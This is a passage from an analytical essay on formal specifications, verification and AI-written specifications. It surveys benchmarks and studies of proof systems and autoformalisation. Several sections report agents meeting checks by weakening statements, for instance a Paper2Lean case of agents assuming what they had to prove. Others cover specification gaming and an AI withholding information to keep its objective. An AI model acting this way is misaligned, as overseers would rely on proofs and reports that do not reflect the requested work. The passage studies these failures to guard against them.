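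Ten computer scientists (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989) replied in a furious letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, accusing Fetzer of attacking a straw man, since researchers had never promised an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer answered that Hoare had. But an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* points out that, in the paper Fetzer cites, Hoare said his confidence was limited by "the reliability of the electronics". Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to give up testing altogether.

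Both sides seem to have been partly right. Fetzer was right that the proof does not cover the machine, which belongs to the trusted base, but the proof about the program's text still holds. The critics did not dispute that conformance is relative. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten, later wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", in a passage that the blogger egdaylight quotes. She added that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements.

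### Every deliverable conforms to something

Suppose there are only three possible deliverables, a, b and c, and treat each specification as the set of deliverables that meet it. There are then eight specifications, from the one that nothing meets to the one that everything meets. Deliverable a meets four of them: {a}, {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, b, c}. By the same count, b and c each meet four.

If we treat a specification as the set of deliverables that meet it, n possible deliverables give 2ⁿ specifications. Each deliverable meets exactly half of them, because every specification that excludes it can be paired with one that differs only by including it. Counting the specifications that a deliverable meets therefore cannot distinguish a brilliant proof from a page of random letters.

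Nobody would write most of these specifications, but discarding the silly ones means ranking specifications, and a ranking needs some basis.

Geach would have said that the basis is the kind of thing a person asks for. Someone who asks for a proof does not pick validity from a list of 2ⁿ options, because an invalid proof is no good as a proof. Smith shows how much a kind can supply by imagining someone trying to write a contract for a refrigerator so precise that they would be happy with anything that met it. The contract might require a temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, a limit of 200 watts, a cost below $100 and a volume of half a cubic metre. A cold plastic bag could still qualify, as could a machine that weighs more than a ton or throws things across the kitchen when someone opens the door. People leave such conditions out because anybody who builds refrigerators knows them.

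This is a good objection to the idea that people choose specifications from scratch, but somebody still chooses what kind of thing to ask for. A person with warm milk asks for a refrigerator rather than a hammer because of what each would do for the milk. The standards for refrigerators and hammers also come from what people use them for, so someone judged those consequences long ago, and later buyers inherit the judgement. Proofs are unusual because the standard of validity does not mention a use. Even so, asking for a proof settles only that the argument must be valid, not which statement to prove.

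### From a theory to a rule

In *Computational Intention*, the philosopher of computer science Raymond Turner (2020) describes what happens when someone chooses a specification. He starts with the definition of the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two given numbers. For 12 and 18, it is 6. By itself, this definition is a piece of mathematics, not a specification. It becomes a specification when an agent gives it "normative governance" over a program, meaning that the agent decides the program must conform to it.

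The same definition can also serve as a hypothesis about what a program does. Suppose somebody finds an unfamiliar program, runs it a few times, and guesses that it computes greatest common divisors. If it then returns 3 instead of 6 for 12 and 18, the guess was wrong and the finder should revise it. Had the definition been the program's specification, the same output would mean that the program was wrong and the programmer should repair it. The formula and the evidence are the same in both cases, but a person has decided whether the definition or the program should be corrected when they disagree.

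Turner thinks a commercial specification usually begins as a theory of what clients want. Developers form the theory by interviewing clients, revise it until people agree on it, and then adopt it as the specification. Turner, borrowing from Wittgenstein, says they have "hardened" an empirical proposition "into a rule", so any later mismatch between program and specification counts against the program.

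The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, co-written by Turner, gives the example of customers who want an app that blocks annoying calls. The specification requires a list of call-centre numbers, which the app updates every n days. The customers' wish does not determine n. A developer might choose 7 over 90 because call centres change their numbers, and a stale list would let more of their calls through. That reasoning involves a small forecast about the world, but the programmer who implements the update needs only the number 7.

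A company could choose a specification for no reason, for example by drawing one from a hat, and a programmer could meet it perfectly. But then nobody would have any reason to want the program. So the premise that choosing a specification requires a reason is too strong, though treating conformance to it as a merit does require one.

### Curiosity, tradition and orders

The claim that the reason always lies in consequences is the weakest of the four. Mathematicians tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for over 350 years, although very little depended on the answer. They tried because the problem was famous, easy to state and hard. Others take up a problem because their teachers worked on it.

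The premise is true of work that people want for some further use. The client with the sales plan, for example, has to forecast what customers will do next year. But the premise is false of work that people want for its own sake, such as a proof for a curious mathematician, who has nothing to forecast. Someone could reply that the mathematician wants to know the answer, and that knowing it is a consequence of getting the proof. That makes the premise true only by stretching the word "consequence" to cover the delivery itself.

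Work chosen out of curiosity can still have consequences. A mathematician may look for a fast way to factor large numbers only because the problem is beautiful. A solution would let people break much of the encryption that protects bank accounts. The mathematician made no judgement about that consequence, and perhaps nobody else did either.

People also adopt specifications because someone told them to. Smith describes a chain that begins with the public wanting peace. The President takes this to mean a strong defence, the Defense Department takes that to mean nuclear weapons, and the weapons designers ask for systems to monitor radar. Finally, a technician has to write a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four volts on a particular wire. Smith asks whose intent counts if correctness means doing what somebody intended.

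The technician chose that specification because an engineer asked for it, not for any reason to do with peace. But somebody near the top of the chain had a reason that concerned effects on the world, and every step down relies on a belief that meeting the narrower request will serve the broader one. In such an organisation, the judgement about consequences is spread across several levels, and everyone can suppose that someone else made it.

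### Disappearing, moving, or moving and getting easier

The argument might seem to support any of these conclusions:

- The judgement about consequences disappears.
- It moves to the chooser of the specification and stays just as hard.
- It moves to the chooser and becomes easier.

Choosing a specification for useful work still involves a judgement about consequences, though work done out of curiosity may never have involved one.

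If only one deliverable meets the specification and the client uses it once, choosing the specification takes the same judgement about consequences as deciding whether to use the deliverable. Suppose a client writes out a whole program and asks for an exact copy. Checking the copy is trivial, but deciding whether to ask for it is as hard as deciding whether to use it. The client with the sales plan is in nearly the same position, because anyone who could list conditions that guaranteed the plan would raise sales by a tenth would already have solved the forecasting problem.

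Most specifications are not like this, and moving the judgement can change who makes it. Someone who knows the crossing can choose the distance, and a programmer who has never watched a train can write the code. If the producer is an AI system whose aims nobody can confirm, its opinion about the effects of its work no longer matters. But the new judge may be worse. The contractor at Robin Rigg, for example, would have done better to measure some steel than to trust the committee that wrote J101.

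Moving the judgement to the choice of specification also means making it earlier. An evaluator can be swayed by the appeal of a finished report, but that appeal cannot influence a specification chosen before the report was written. The disadvantage is that the person choosing the specification knows less. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain that people sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose, because they expect to learn more and renegotiate, or because a court will be better informed later. Fixing the whole specification at the start gives up the benefit of that later knowledge.

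The producer no longer needs to forecast consequences. To find an x with check(s, x) = 1, a theorem prover needs information about numbers but none about who will read the proof. Smith noticed that, because human behaviour is hard to specify, designers are under pressure to describe only what happens inside the machine. They can then prove that the system will raise the voltage on a certain line, although people want a system that launches a missile only if the attack is real. In this case the programmer leaves all the forecasting to somebody else, who may not realise it.

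### One specification for 500 programs

The clearest saving comes from reuse. Suppose a hospital group needs 500 small programs, each of which exports patient records from a different database into a common format. A reviewer takes three hours to read one program and judge what will happen when staff use it. Reviewing them all takes

500 × 3 = 1,500 hours.

Instead, a team could spend 40 hours writing one specification for the exports. A machine would check that each program conforms, and a person would spend half an hour confirming that the specification suits each database. That takes

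40 + 500 × 0.5 = 290 hours.

Both methods take a total of 48 hours for 16 programs, and the shared specification takes less time for 17 or more. The half hour is included because someone reusing the specification still has to judge each setting, for example by noticing that one hospital stores dates in an unusual way.

Reusing a specification also changes how errors are distributed. Suppose each separately reviewed program has a one-in-50 chance of being harmful, independently of the others. Suppose also that the team has a one-in-50 chance of leaving a gap in the shared specification that makes every program harmful. The expected number of harmful programs is ten either way. With separate reviews, the hospitals will almost certainly have some harmful programs, probably around ten. With the shared specification, there is a 98 per cent chance that they have none and a 2 per cent chance that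 all 500 are harmful. The wrong number in J101 was a shared error of this kind.

If hospitals can cope with ten faulty exports but not with 500, the shared specification looks worse, at least when the team spends only 40 hours on it. But the group has saved 1,210 hours and can spend several hundred of them looking for gaps in that one document. This is possible only once the judgement is in one place, though I suspect few organisations do it, because they usually share a specification to save time.

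### Specifications as long as the program

Reading a specification instead of the deliverable helps most when the specification is much shorter, as with the one-line definition of the Riemann hypothesis. But Smith warned that formal specifications tend to be extremely complex and as prone to mistakes as programs.

The specification for a program that calculates income tax has to include every rate, allowance and exception, because the right answer is whatever the law requires. Suppose a tax code contains 1,000 yes-or-no details that follow from no general principle. There are fewer specifications under 1,000 bits than there are possible tax codes, so each code can't have its own. Arbitrary details therefore take up as much room in the specification as in the program.

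A long specification still has some use. Jones compares verification to having two teams write the same program and looking for differences. This exposes any slip that only one team makes, but it does not help if both teams misread the same tax rule.

Conditions of use can make a specification longer still. Smith imagines a customer who puts a running toaster inside the refrigerator and complains that the temperature is above 6 degrees. Other customers run the refrigerator upside down or unplug it. Each refrigerator fails the written condition because of how the customer uses it. To exclude such complaints, the contract would have to describe proper use, and it isn't obvious where that description would end.

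### The set of conforming outputs

Short specifications usually leave the producer some choice. Smith's example is a program that takes a number C and must return numbers A and B such that A × B = C. Its author has a proof that it meets the specification. The author gives it 14 and expects 2 and 7, but it returns 1 and 14. The author then specifies that neither number may be 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14.

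Counting the whole-number pairs that conform when C is 14 shows what each repair achieves:

| Specification | Conforming pairs |
|---|---|
| A × B = C | 8 |
| The same, and neither A nor B is 1 | 6 |
| The same, and both A and B are greater than 1 | 2 |

The last two pairs, 2 × 7 and 7 × 2, differ only in their order, so the author can stop there. But if C is 13, no pair meets the strictest specification, so the author has to decide what the program should do with a prime.

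A proof of conformance shows that the output is in the conforming set, so it guarantees only the value of the set's worst member. Suppose three programs meet the hospital group's specification for exports. One works smoothly and is worth 10 to the group. Another is clumsy but usable and is worth 6. The third produces the same correct file but also sends a copy of the records to a stranger, which the specification does not forbid, and is worth −50.

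If the producer picks at random, the expected value is

(10 + 6 − 50) / 3 ≈ −11.3.

A hostile producer picks the third program, and the group gets −50. If the group also requires that the program send nothing over the network, the third program no longer conforms. A random choice is then worth 8 to the group, and a hostile choice is worth 6. The extra requirement therefore improves the group's result by about 19 when the choice is random and by 56 when it is hostile.

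The difference grows with the number of conforming programs. Suppose there are a million, one worth −50 and the rest worth 10. A random choice is worth 9.99994 on average, and the group could try thousands of programs without finding the bad one. A hostile producer that can find it will still deliver it. Good results from careless or well-meaning producers are therefore poor evidence about what a specification rules out.

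Even a producer who isn't hostile will deliver the bad program if it is the easiest to write and they want to save effort. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a related problem, in which a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute means less of another. They prove that if the machine's optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible level.

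Their example is a website that recommends content. The designer cares about the sum of four scores: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the scores can sum to at most 100. Suppose each score starts at 5, for a total of 20, and none can fall below zero. A machine that maximises only revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.1 each and drives the others to zero. Its own measure rises from 10 to 14.1, while the designer's total falls from 20 to 14.1. Under further conditions, the loss can be arbitrarily large if the missing attributes can fall low enough.

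A pass-or-fail check is safer in this respect, because a producer gains nothing by doing more than is needed to pass. The danger returns when the producer also wants to save time or money, because they can do so by neglecting any property the specification leaves out.

Adding conditions does not always help either. It can never lower the guaranteed value, as long as something still meets the specification, because the worst deliverable that still qualifies is at least as good as the worst that qualified before. But it can change what people deliver. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recall an argument by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom that a school may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to reward test scores. Teachers on a fixed salary could also neglect creative problem-solving, but tying their pay to scores gives them a reason to.

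### Terms that nobody writes down

People routinely rely on incomplete specifications without getting the worst result the specification allows. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain this with a contract that pays a worker a fixed sum for each box carried across a room and does not mention vases. If a vase appears in the way, the worker walks around it. A robot with the same terms as its reward would knock the vase over, since the reward is the same either way.

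The worker's contract contains more than its written terms. A court might charge the worker for the vase, other employers might hear about it, and the worker would probably feel ashamed. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not oblige the buyer to pay for rotten ones. Law and custom rule out most of the bad deliverables that the written terms would allow, and they do so before anyone starts work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need some way to consult the same norms, because designers cannot write a complete reward, just as lawyers cannot write a complete contract.

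They do not think programming in a rule against breaking vases would be enough. The boxes might contain equipment for trauma patients, in which case nobody would care about the vase, or the vase might be sacred to those patients. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) similarly proposes that developers borrow the methods lawyers use to apply general rules to particular cases, since the law already treats its rules as incomplete.

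There is some evidence that language models can recover unwritten terms. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) took real contracts, hid a term the parties had negotiated, and asked people and language models to predict it from the rest. Ordinary readers were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59 per cent of the time, and language models 88 per cent. When the parties had agreed to something unusual, the models' accuracy fell to about 60 per cent.

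This impressive result suggests that a written agreement contains a lot of information about what it leaves out. But the drop is a problem because clients with unusual needs are the ones whom ordinary expectations protect least. Also, somebody had already thought of the hidden terms and written them down, which nobody had done for the moon at Thule.

Using implied terms also makes the check less attractive. If judges, human or machine, read the unwritten terms into a specification after seeing the deliverable, they may disagree, and the producer has a reason to persuade them. Part of the judgement about consequences is then made after delivery. The client can avoid this by writing the predicted terms into the specification before work begins, but then has to decide whether the predictions are right.

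### Changing the specification after seeing the results

People seldom choose a specification once and leave it alone. For example, Gerwin Klein, who worked on the verified kernel seL4, told Paulson that developers still test verified code, partly to confirm that its interface is what they intended. If such a test failed, they would have a reason to change the specification, even though the proof was sound.

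Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that regular revision also helps in their model. If the person can update the machine's objective as the state of the world changes, the machine can produce value where a fixed objective would eventually have destroyed it. The chooser then only needs to notice bad consequences while they are still small and reversible, rather than foresee every consequence at the start, though this may not be possible with a missile system.

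Revision does bring consequences back into the process, through the person who revises the specification. A producer that cares only about meeting the present specification will ignore the possibility of revision. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a machine that expects a person to rewrite its objective may withhold information to keep its current one. A hospital that revises its specification for exports relies on reports of what went wrong. If the system that writes the programs also writes those reports, the hospital needs another way to find out.

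## Specifications written by machines

A hospital group that wants a specification for its export programs could save most of the 40 hours of writing by giving the job to a language model. Someone would type a request in ordinary English, and the model would return a formal specification, a program, and a proof that the program conforms. The work then goes through four stages:

request → specification → program and proof → check

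Even when a kernel certifies that a program meets its specification, no checker can certify that the specification matches the request. This was also true when people wrote specifications, but there is a new difficulty when one system writes both the specification and the program. The system can get check(s, x) = 1 either by improving the program x or by choosing an easier specification s, including one that every program meets.

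### Sound and complete specifications

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) defines exactly when a formal specification matches a request. Let M be the set of input-output pairs that the request allows, and F the set that the specification allows. The specification is *sound* if F ⊆ M, meaning that it allows only pairs the request allows, and *complete* if M ⊆ F, meaning that it allows all of them. It is *faithful* if F = M.

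They illustrate this with a search through a sorted list. Given a number k, the program must return the leftmost position of k, counting from 0, or −1 if k is not in the list. For the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and k = 20, the answer is 1. A specification that requires only that the returned position contain k is unsound because it would also allow 2 or 3, and a kernel would certify a program that returned the position of any of the three 20s. A specification that omits the −1 case is incomplete and would reject correct programs. Those rejections are annoying, but somebody will probably notice them, whereas an unsound specification gives no such warning.

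Mistakes about the input can be just as easy to miss. If the specification assumes that no number occurs twice, it does not cover this list, and a program proved to meet the specification could still return anything for the list.

### Translating mathematics into Lean

*Autoformalisation* is the translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) asked eight AI systems to translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without proving them. They accepted a translation if it compiled and the language models GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave it at least nine out of ten for faithfulness.

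The most successful of the eight was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search Mathlib and read Lean's error messages. It produced 198 translations that compiled, but the two judges accepted only 131. Three human reviewers then examined the other 67 and judged 54 of them unfaithful by majority vote.

One of the 54 concerned a nonempty set of square matrices that is closed under products and inverses. The textbook states that such a set contains the identity matrix. The Lean version looks the same, but Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the conditions but does not contain the identity, so the Lean statement is false. Gemini and one human reviewer still gave the translation ten out of ten, while the other two reviewers gave it five and two.

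Error messages helped the agent write valid Lean more than they helped it preserve the meaning. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the messages and no other tool, the number of translations that compiled rose from 54 to 203, and the number that the judges accepted rose from 45 to 127. So 67 of the 149 extra translations that compiled did not preserve the meaning, according to the judges.

Newer models do far better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote valid Lean for about 95 per cent of the statements. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83 per cent from each model, compared with 21 per cent of its own unaided attempts. It rejected 54 translations that compiled, but a review by two later models found only four real errors among them, and most of the other rejections were GPT-5.2's mistakes. The review is somewhat generous, because it had missed about one error in six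 when Zhang and colleagues compared it with human verdicts, and because Opus was reviewing some of its own work. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted.

It also makes the judge less useful. Let e be the share of translations that are unfaithful, m the share of unfaithful ones that the judge accepts, and f the share of faithful ones that it rejects. The share of rejections that are real errors is

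e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f].

Suppose m and f are both 10 per cent, so the judge accepts one in ten unfaithful translations and rejects one in ten faithful ones. If 300 of 1,000 translations are unfaithful, it rejects 270 of those and 70 faithful ones, so 79 per cent of its rejections are real errors. If only ten are unfaithful, it rejects nine of those and 99 faithful ones, so 8 per cent of its rejections are real errors, and a person who checks them may be tempted to stop.

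### Changing the statement to finish the proof

Asking for a proof as well removes false statements, such as the one about matrices, but not statements that are too easy.

*Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to convert 20 research papers on optimisation, including their proofs, into Lean. Every project compiled without a "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Two experts per paper then compared the 494 formal items with the originals and judged 473 (95.7 per cent) faithful. Lean had also accepted complete proofs of the other 21. The conversions of 13 papers had no errors, while one had six among its 24 items.

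In this system, one agent writes each statement, another compares it with the paper, and the system freezes the statement before proving starts. But if the proof fails repeatedly and the planning agent decides that an assumption is missing, the system may add it. This is often right, because papers leave a lot unsaid and may state the missing condition elsewhere in the text. In one case, though, the agents assumed the key facts they were supposed to prove.

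A crude version of the same move would be to take the theorem that there are infinitely many primes and add the assumption that every prime has a larger prime after it. Lean would accept the one-line proof, and its list of axioms would not include the added assumption, because that assumption is part of the theorem's statement. An agent can do this without intending to deceive, as long as it is under pressure to finish and has permission to edit the statement.

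### Benchmarks for program specifications

Some tests of verified programming start from a finished specification. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) supplied 12,504 formal specifications and asked language models to write programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27 per cent in Lean. Adding a description in ordinary language made no significant difference. This is unsurprising, because a program could pass by meeting the specification even if the specification contradicted the description.

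In *VERINA*, Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) also asked models to write the specification. The best general model at the time, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6 per cent of 189 tasks and a sound and complete specification for 52.3 per cent, but managed a proof for only 4.9 per cent.

*CLEVER* (2025) set a stricter test with 161 programming problems. For each problem, a model had to write a specification and prove it equivalent to a hidden specification written by a person, then write a program and prove that it met the hidden specification. The best systems completed all four steps for one problem.

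A year later, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran newer agents on the same problems and found that much of the difficulty came from the human-written specifications used as the answer key. They judged 80 of the 161 faulty, and the benchmark's creators accepted every finding. In 15 cases the writer had written "P and Q" where the meaning was "if P, then Q". For example, if the request is to return 0 when a list is empty, the faulty form requires both that the list be empty and that the program return 0. No program can satisfy that requirement when the list has something in it.

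By the agents' judgement, which Sosso and colleagues inspected, Claude wrote a valid specification for 159 of the problems over three runs, but it could prove a match with the hidden specification for only 67. For short exercises like these, Claude's drafts seem to have been more reliable than the human ones. This makes having a person write the specification a weaker answer to the problem of faithfulness than it sounds, though the problem remains.

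Agarwal and colleagues used harder problems. They took 581 from Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and tested each specification on examples instead of comparing it with a human one. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8 per cent of the problems, compared with 57.8 per cent for GPT-5.3-Codex. Both models are now several releases old. In a further check of 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a faulty specification, it could write a correct Python program for 153. Solving a problem can therefore be easier for a model than stating exactly what counts as a solution.

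### Specifications copied from faulty code

If the program already exists, a model can make verification easier by writing a specification that describes what the program does. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a correct program that counts the cells in a diamond-shaped figure by returning 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 had only the code, it put the same formula in the specification, and the verifier passed it at once. When the model also had the request, which defines each figure by adding a layer of cells to the one before, it wrote a specification that followed this definition, and the verifier could not complete the proof.

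The second specification is arguably more faithful, but a system that keeps only specifications it can prove would discard it. If the programmer had mistyped the formula, a specification copied from the code would have repeated the mistake and passed just as quickly. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) notes that a successful proof is reliable evidence that the program conforms to the specification, while a failed one may be due to the specification, the prover or the difficulty of the problem.

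Wang and colleagues then gave three models 903 faulty programs, each with the original request, without mentioning that the programs were wrong. A faithful specification should make the verification fail, but each model wrote one for only about a quarter of the programs. Most of the other specifications did no direct harm, because they were invalid or failed verification for some other reason. But in 185 of the 2,709 attempts, the verifier passed a faulty program. The researchers judged that the specification was too weak to expose the fault in 74 of these cases and that the code had misled the model in the other 111.

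*Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives a good example of a weak specification, which requires only that a list's length be at least zero. Every list meets this condition, whether or not the program is correct.

An obvious remedy is to settle the preconditions and postconditions before the model sees the code. Wang and colleagues tried a version of this by having the model first work out from the request alone what the program should do. The number of faithful specifications for faulty programs rose only from 676 to 680. Several rounds of repair raised it to 799, which is still under 30 per cent. The models ran with reasoning mode off, so current systems with it on would presumably do better.

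### Erdős problem 124

In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved in Lean a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had been open for almost 30 years. Take some whole numbers, all at least 3, such as 3, 4 and 7, and list their powers:

1, 3, 9, 27, ...
1, 4, 16, 64, ...
1, 7, 49, 343, ...

Suppose that the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each starting number d, add up to at least 1. For the starting numbers 3, 4 and 7, the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1. Is every large enough whole number then a sum of entries in the lists, with each entry used at most once?

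It is, and the proof is short. Let N be any entry. The powers of d smaller than N add up to at least (N − 1)/(d − 1). Adding this over all the starting numbers gives at least N − 1, so no entry exceeds the sum of all smaller entries by more than 1. Therefore, if the entries so far make every number up to some total, the next entry extends the run without skipping any.

The argument needs the 1s. The version in the original 1996 paper leaves them out, and can leave out other small powers too. The smallest entry is then at least 3, so 1 and 2 can't be made, and a mathematician has the much harder task of proving that every number beyond some point can be.

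Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked the Lean community's forum whether the result was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard answered that somebody who knew Erdős's problems should first confirm the statement. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects them, did so a few hours later. He wrote that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question, in two fairly obscure collections in 1997. But it was the easier of two versions, and the proof did not appear to apply to the harder one. Bloom thought Erdős might have meant the harder version and written it down wrongly, though he called this pure speculation.

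So the Lean statement was faithful to the text. If there was a mistake, Erdős made it in his original wording. Such doubts are common with old problems. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of problems that Erdős had stated unclearly.

A surprisingly easy proof is a reason to recheck the statement. The system in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) exposed several faulty formal statements during attempts to prove open conjectures.

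### Ways to test a specification

People can test a specification on examples with known answers. One of Ye and colleagues' tasks is to remove the item at a given position from a list. When the program is asked to remove the third item from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, the specification must accept the output 1, 2, 4, 5. It must reject 1, 2, 4, which is too short, and 2, 2, 4, 5, where an earlier item has changed. *Spec-Harness* (2026) applies the same idea to Java and scores preconditions and postconditions separately, so a low score shows which one needs repair.

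When Agarwal and colleagues tested GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications with only good examples, it passed on 77 per cent of their problems. Adding bad examples lowered that to 58 per cent. Many of the bad examples came from contestants who had been trying to break each other's programs. When the researchers instead asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that had failed a test.

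Examples can still miss cases that nobody has thought of. Earlier researchers tested CLEVER's human-written specifications on automatically generated examples and flagged 18 problems as defective, far fewer than Sosso and colleagues later found.

Another method is to prove something that ought to follow from the specification. For example, one can prove from a good specification of the list search that each input has exactly one right answer. The version that allows any of the three 20s fails this test. The method is good at finding specifications that are too weak, but a contradictory specification passes every such test, so it also helps to produce one program that meets the specification. Trying to prove a program correct is a less reliable way to test a specification. For 34 of CLEVER's faulty specifications, Claude wrote a program and proved that it conformed.

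A model can also translate the specification back into ordinary language, so that a requester who does not know Lean can read it. This would expose a missing −1 in the list search, but probably not the error about matrices. That mistake is in Mathlib's definition of an inverse, so a natural translation of the Lean statement is the textbook's own sentence. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) offers a more careful comparison, which links individual phrases to parts of the formal statement and records the definitions and assumptions behind each judgement. A reader who followed the link from "inverses" to Mathlib's definition might see the problem.

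Finally, several models can draft the specification independently, and a prover can test whether the drafts are equivalent. Equivalent drafts can still be wrong, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini accepted 98.7 per cent of the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, but they do not count this as independent confirmation. CLEVER's test also treated any two specifications that no program can meet as equivalent, because it checked only whether every program that met one also met the other. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind.

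Disagreement does not always mean that a draft is wrong, either. In 13 of CLEVER's problems, the description allowed a sensible reading that differed from the hidden specification. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to list every admissible reading of 105 problems that it had not yet matched. It produced 290 candidates, and only 15 matched the hidden specification. A prover cannot choose between two sensible readings, but it can help find an input on which they differ, so that somebody can ask the client which answer is right. This may be the best use of independent drafts, if the client is available and knows the answer.

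### What is left for people to do

In December 2025, Martin Kleppmann expected that once proofs became easy to produce, the challenge would move to defining the specification correctly. He regards this as progress because writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand. He also expects AI agents to help by translating between formal and ordinary language, and thinks the risk that they may lose some subtleties is manageable.

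The results from mathematics mostly support him, at least for textbook statements and the latest models. The results from faulty programs are less encouraging, because the model was given the request but sometimes described the code instead. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) treats the gap between what users mean and what programs do as the main obstacle to reliable AI-written software. It proposes matching the effort to the need, from a few tests that rule out likely misreadings to a full specification with a proof. For a hospital's export program, a few well-chosen examples might be more useful than a long formal document that nobody at the hospital can read.

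Both proposals leave a person to decide what the program should do. Don Syme, who designed the programming language F#, went further in April 2026 with Lean Squad, which also automates the choice of what to verify. This makes sense for old code that nobody would otherwise verify, since any true theorem about it is a gain and a failed proof may uncover a fault.

Deciding which properties deserve a proof requires some idea of what would go wrong without them. A system that chooses the properties must therefore consider consequences or use some other standard, such as what is easy to prove. If it chooses what is easy to prove, it could prove many theorems about how a payment program formats dates without checking whether the money goes to the right person.

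## How much valuable work can be checked this way

A payment program must above all send the money to the right person, and people can at least state and prove this property. Nobody can prove that a sales plan will succeed or that a letter of condolence is kind, although people value both. The usefulness of formal checks therefore depends on how much work is like the payment program.

### Four grades of work

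Work falls into roughly four grades, according to how people find out whether it is good:

| Grade | Example | How people find out |
|---|---|---|
| Fully checked | The prime factors of a large number | Confirm that each is prime, and multiply them |
| Partly checked | A change to a program | Run the tests, then have somebody read the code |
| Scored by judges | A legal memo | Ask experienced lawyers, perhaps with a marking scheme |
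| Settled by events | The plan to raise sales by a tenth | Wait for next year's sales |

The check on the prime factors is complete, because someone who wants a number's factors has no use for style or tact in the answer. The theorem about lean-zip, the verified compression library, establishes that the data comes back intact, which is essential, but not that the files get smaller.

The same deliverable can belong to different grades for different people. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is fully checked for a programmer who relies on the theorem, but only partly checked for a mathematician who wants to understand it. TheZvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Both versions prove the theorem, so the cut made no difference to the programmer, but the mathematician now has far less to read.

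Far more work can be scored than can be formally checked, because people can give marks out of ten to anything they can read, including a poem. A formal check, check(s, x), depends only on the specification s and the output x, while a score, score(s, x, j), also depends on the judge j. A *rubric*, a list of points for the judge to look for, breaks one large judgement into several small ones, and judges may then agree more often. But whether the work meets a point such as "the argument is persuasive" still depends on the judge.

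Judges can also score work whose quality can be known only from later events. An executive who gives a sales plan eight out of ten is forecasting how well it will work, and next year's sales may show that the forecast was wrong.

Developers can train AI systems on scores as well as on formal checks. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries out many outputs and learns to produce more of those that earn a high reward. The reward can come from a proof checker, a person with a rubric, or another AI model acting as a judge. So a system can learn a kind of work even if no one can check that work formally.

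### What software tests leave out

Researchers can measure how much automatic tests miss by showing the tested software to the people who would have to maintain it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a study of this kind, using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. For each problem, an AI system proposes a change to the code, known as a pull request, and the problem counts as solved if the new code passes a set of tests.

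METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. They reviewed 296 changes by five AI models without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have rejected about half the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

To adjust the maintainers' approval rates, METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. They approved only 68 per cent. METR counted that rate as a score of 100 per cent, so a model with a 34 per cent approval rate would score 34/68, or 50 per cent. On this scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests.

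The 68 per cent figure means that maintainers turned down almost a third of the work once judged good enough for their own projects. Competent people therefore disagree about part of what the tests leave out.

Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style and others because they broke code elsewhere or did not fix the original problem. Better tests could catch many of these functional faults, so the gap overstates how much of the work cannot be checked. The models also had only one attempt and could not respond to comments as a human contributor would. The newest of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now over a year old.

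Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so they may reject another change that solves the problem equally well. METR looked for this and found it in only one of 27 problems.

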